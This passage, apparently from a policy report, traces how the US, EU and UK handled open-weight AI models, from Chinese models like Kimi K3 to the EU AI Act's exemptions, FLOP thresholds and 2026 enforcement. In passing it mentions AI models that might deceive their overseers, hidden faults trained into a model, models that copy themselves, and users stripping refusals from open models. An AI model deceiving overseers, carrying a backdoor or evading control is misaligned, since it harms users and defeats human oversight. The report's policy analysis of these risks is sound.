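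The exemption is odd if the purpose of the reviews is to find dangerous abilities in time, because a developer cannot recall an open model after a bad result. In 2024 the NTIA had recommended that the government decide which models should undergo testing before their weights were published. American open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so one possible defence is that reviews of closed models may give enough warning of what open models will soon do. That defence would fail if an American company published an open model as capable as the best closed ones. The guidelines are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have planned for that.

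### What to do about Chinese models

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led U.S. officials to consider restricting open models, but only Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly trained the model on the outputs of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against companies that did this. Shepard and Eastland reported that Kratsios's remarks had made people fear a ban on open weights, and that the Chinese government had threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

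By mid-October the government had not penalised the Chinese developers. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that they had not been put on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Listing Moonshot could have made it harder for the company to buy American technology for its next model, but people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have had it. Members of Congress focused on the government's own purchases. One proposal for the armed forces would also exclude models substantially derived from Chinese ones, so that a contractor could not fine-tune Kimi and sell it under a new name.

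In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they used. The Hindustan Times, which carried the report, described this as a way to "name and shame" companies without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration. Officials feared that cheap models would make American businesses dependent on China. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models, were all Chinese. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

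Airbnb, which uses an Alibaba model for customer service, said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which kept its data separate and protected. A company that runs downloaded weights on American machines doesn't have to send any data to China, which addresses one common worry about Chinese technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replied that risks remain even then. For example, a developer could have trained hidden faults into a model.

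Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted to go further than disclosure. *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, a Reuters report of 24 November carried by HuffPost, said they had urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also wanted American open-model developers to have more access to computing power. A White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. People familiar with the matter said Trump and Vice President JD Vance had intervened to help Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models.

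That support has mostly meant leaving developers alone. In August the White House published a strategy for the technologies it considers critical to national security. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy's 24 pages never mention open weights, though they list 12 branches of AI. The White House described the strategy's lists as not comprehensive, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy still had a separate AI plan to write, so the omission may not mean much. But after three years of official praise, developers who had hoped for money or computing power had received little of either.

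### How much came from the fear of extinction?

SB 1047 is the American proposal that most clearly followed from the extinction warnings, because the organisation behind the best-known warning sponsored it. It would have affected open models, but it never became law. Its successor, SB 53, kept the concern about loss of control but dropped the provisions that had worried open-source developers most.

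The influence of the extinction warnings on Biden's order is harder to judge. People concerned about catastrophe helped write the order, and it covered models that might deceive their overseers. But the two senators who questioned Meta about open weights in June 2023 were worried about fraud and harassment, and the order's example of the danger was that users could remove safeguards. Biden might well have ordered the same study without the extinction warnings. The warnings probably made AI more urgent for the White House and helped people with detailed proposals get a hearing, but the NTIA still did not recommend restrictions.

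From 2025 onwards, concerns about China and cyberattacks explain federal decisions much better than fear of extinction does. The administration put pressure on Anthropic over its closed models because of concern about hacking. Because of rivalry with China, it also promoted American open models and considered penalties for Chinese ones. An official who mainly feared that an AI system might escape human control would have little reason to treat equally capable American and Chinese open models differently.

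## What did the European Union and the United Kingdom do about open models?

The European Union (EU) has a law that binds developers of open models. The United Kingdom does not, although its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on the most extreme dangers of AI in 2023. That year, EU legislators were finishing a product safety bill they had started two years earlier. The resulting AI Act spares most open models some paperwork and treats the largest ones much like closed models.

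### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would regulate AI much as the EU regulates lifts or medical devices, with the strictest duties for the riskiest uses. The maker of a program that screens job applicants, for example, would have to test and document it. The first draft did not cover general-purpose models. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

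The debate over general-purpose systems began before ChatGPT. National governments took it up in late 2021, when the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, was already urging legislators to cover such systems. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, the governments agreed that some duties for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose ones.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act was tougher on open developers. It would have required anyone releasing a foundation model, even under an open-source licence, to assess and reduce its foreseeable risks before release. That summer, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other supporters of openness asked for requirements that small and non-profit developers could meet.

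In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most binding duties for all such models, open or closed. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied a model. Jeremy Howard and Andrew Ng also made this argument for regulating uses.

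France and Germany also had AI companies to protect. Mistral, in France, was seven months old, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had just announced more than $500 million in funding. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the Act should go back to being a product safety law. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, warned that the Act could kill the company.

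Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December that put binding duties on all general-purpose models, with light duties for most and heavier ones for the most capable. President Macron complained three days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent, but France accepted the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard Mistral presented as an independent European champion of open AI. Mistral had never promised to publish everything, but it evidently wanted light rules for any model it might sell.

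### What an open developer has to do

Under the main duties in the European Commission's current text of *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there, according to *Navigating the AI Act*, by the accountancy firm BDO.

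| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | yes | no | yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

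Recital 104, one of the non-binding notes that introduce the law, explains the two remaining duties. A developer can publish a model's weights without revealing much about the training data or whether its use respected copyright, so publishing them does not fulfil either duty.

The exemption does not cover a model with "systemic risk", which roughly means it is among the most capable models or has a very wide reach. Legislators thought an open licence was not enough reason to exempt such a model. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold, though a provider can try to show that its model is an exception.

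*Recital 111* addresses some weaknesses of a fixed threshold. The European Commission should adjust the figure as methods and hardware improve, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The total also includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A developer that trains a model on another model's answers has to count the computation used to produce those answers, though the recital does not mention the computation used to train that other model.

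Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents without undue delay, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*. None of these duties forbids publishing the weights or requires a provider to be able to switch off other people's copies. But the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk, so the developer of an open model can't sensibly assess only the version that refuses dangerous requests.

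The duty to protect a model from theft makes little sense once anyone can download it. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. The code requires protection only until the developer publishes or deletes the weights. It also exempts models less capable than one the public can already download, much as Biden's export rule did.

### Which models count as open source?

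The law firm Orrick pointed out in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the Act does not define "open source", which gave the Commission some freedom to interpret the term. The Commission interpreted it in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), these guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

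To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code. Mixtral, which failed the Open Source Initiative's test, could therefore pass this one. But the Commission excludes licences that permit only research or require very large companies to seek separate permission, which rules out Llama.

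Charging for a model can also end the exemption. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exemption does not cover components that developers monetise, except in transactions between very small companies. Under the same recital, putting a component in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation.

The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 13B is a fairly small open model, with 13 billion weights, trained on about 5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above 10²³, which the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But it is only about one twenty-sixth of the systemic-risk threshold, and the model has a standard open-source licence, so the Allen Institute needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the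 training data. It has already published the data.

The largest Llama 3.1 model, at nearly four times the threshold, would lose the exemption even under a fully open-source licence, and Meta would have all the duties in the table's last column. But the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, including both of these models.

The threshold works less well for DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. R1's base model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The later training that produced R1 added little by comparison. Unless the Commission designated it individually, R1 would have had the same light duties as OLMo, despite being one of the most capable open models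 in the world.

The guidelines also limit the duties of people who adapt models. Someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider, with duties of their own, only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Hardly any volunteer will reach that threshold, nor will someone who removes a model's refusals using little computation. The Act's duties for general-purpose models therefore do little about altered copies beyond what the original developer does before release.

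### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. A fine for inadequate safety precautions can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

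The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The other set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

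The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. The duty to summarise training data also applies to open models, so some of the 30 companies may well release them. But the Commission later confirmed questioning two companies about safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was still gathering information from them, while campaigners urged it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. No fine or order against a developer for publishing weights had become public.

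Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026) reported in October that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre were also testing Chinese open models, alongside American and European systems. The research centre ran the models on its own secure machines and had not negotiated special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The work is a scientific comparison, not an enforcement case.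 It is also a small example of what open weights make possible, because the cybersecurity agency had needed American companies to give it access to their closed models.

The same article mentions that a leading German technology company had just dropped Mistral in favour of Chinese open models. The governments that fought for light rules in 2023 hoped to protect European developers, but light rules also help any foreign developer whose open models are better or cheaper.

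Europeans have lost access to some open models, though not because of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. In 2024 Meta denied people and companies based in the EU access to the versions of Llama that could process images. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main difficulty was privacy law. A newer rule may affect open image models more directly. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the separate exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover prohibited ones. It is not yet clear how regulators will apply the ban to a general image model that somebody else has adapted.

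### Britain's summit and its institute

In March 2023, before most of the extinction warnings, the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators without new laws. Its language soon became much more dramatic. In June, newspapers reported that Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford had warned that within two years AI could become powerful enough to kill many humans. Nerlich found a Times headline from the same period that described the planned summit as an attempt to "rein in ‘existential’ AI risk".

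In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in full. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk and that experts disagreed about it. He also said his government would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to study the technology.

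The UK government's summit papers treated open models as one possible source of danger. In one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, new open-source models appear with startling autonomy, and a few people use them for attacks or cause serious accidents. A separate guide for companies recommended protecting model weights from theft, but the government did not propose to stop anyone from publishing their own weights.

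The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not use the word "extinction" or mention open models. Countries as different as the United States, China and France had to agree on it, and France was then trying to spare Mistral from EU AI rules.

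The defenders of openness at the summit included Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Stability AI and the Mozilla Foundation. Afterwards, in *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mozilla complained that the summit had begun from "concerns around existential risks", relied too much on companies regulating themselves, and included hints of support for licensing language models. It also warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. Mozilla preferred Biden's order, which had asked for a study of open weights, and welcomed signs that the EU was considering the question too.

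Britain never adopted licensing. The new institute can test models but can't block a release, and the government said at the launch that the institute was not a regulator. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but only voluntarily. Kapoor and colleagues noted in early 2024 that the institute had listed open weights among its priorities. It has since measured how far the best open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, and has tested at least one open model before its weights were released.

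Sunak's reason for not legislating made sense in 2023, when there was little evidence about what models could do. Britain also held back because it wanted AI companies to invest there and because most of the developers it worried about, apart from Google DeepMind, were based abroad. A British ban on publishing weights would not have stopped Meta or DeepSeek from publishing theirs.

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the UK government had come to focus too narrowly on high-stakes AI safety. The committee thought apocalyptic predictions were exaggerated, and urged ministers to guard against regulatory capture and to consider the benefits of open models for competition.

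The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and won the election in July 2024. The new government repeated the promise that month but had not introduced such a bill by late 2026. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. The same month, the government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover some open models adapted for that purpose, but the proposal responded to an existing harm.

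### How extinction warnings reached the European law

The British government spoke most openly of extinction but passed no law limiting the release of general-purpose models. The EU's rules grew out of a bill that the Commission had proposed two years before the warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the AI Act as a law about present harms rather than speculative future ones. That fairly describes the Act's original core, such as the rules for hiring software, but it fits the part on systemic risk less well.

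In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament. Recital 110 of the Act, which lists the systemic risks, does not mention extinction. The largest disaster it describes would affect "an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. But it also lists risks from models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

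That last phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had endorsed five weeks before the EU's negotiators reached their deal. The recital is not binding, but the Commission has since made loss of control one of the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Partly because of the UK's summit, developers of open models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore have to consider that risk before release in the EU. The UK has no such requirement.

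The EU exempted smaller open models after open-source developers asked for proportionate duties and legislators accepted that openness helps research and innovation. National industrial interests explain well why the duties on most models are light, since France, Germany and Italy wanted them lighter still. They explain the exemption less well, because the three governments wanted to spare closed models too, and Mistral soon had one to sell. Fear of catastrophe probably mattered more in setting the exemption's limit than in creating it.

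By 2026 European officials were worried about AI systems escaping control but wary of talk about extinction. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that the EU supported a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, while President Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax". According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that companies' warnings about human extinction might be part of their marketing, and that a company which says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market.
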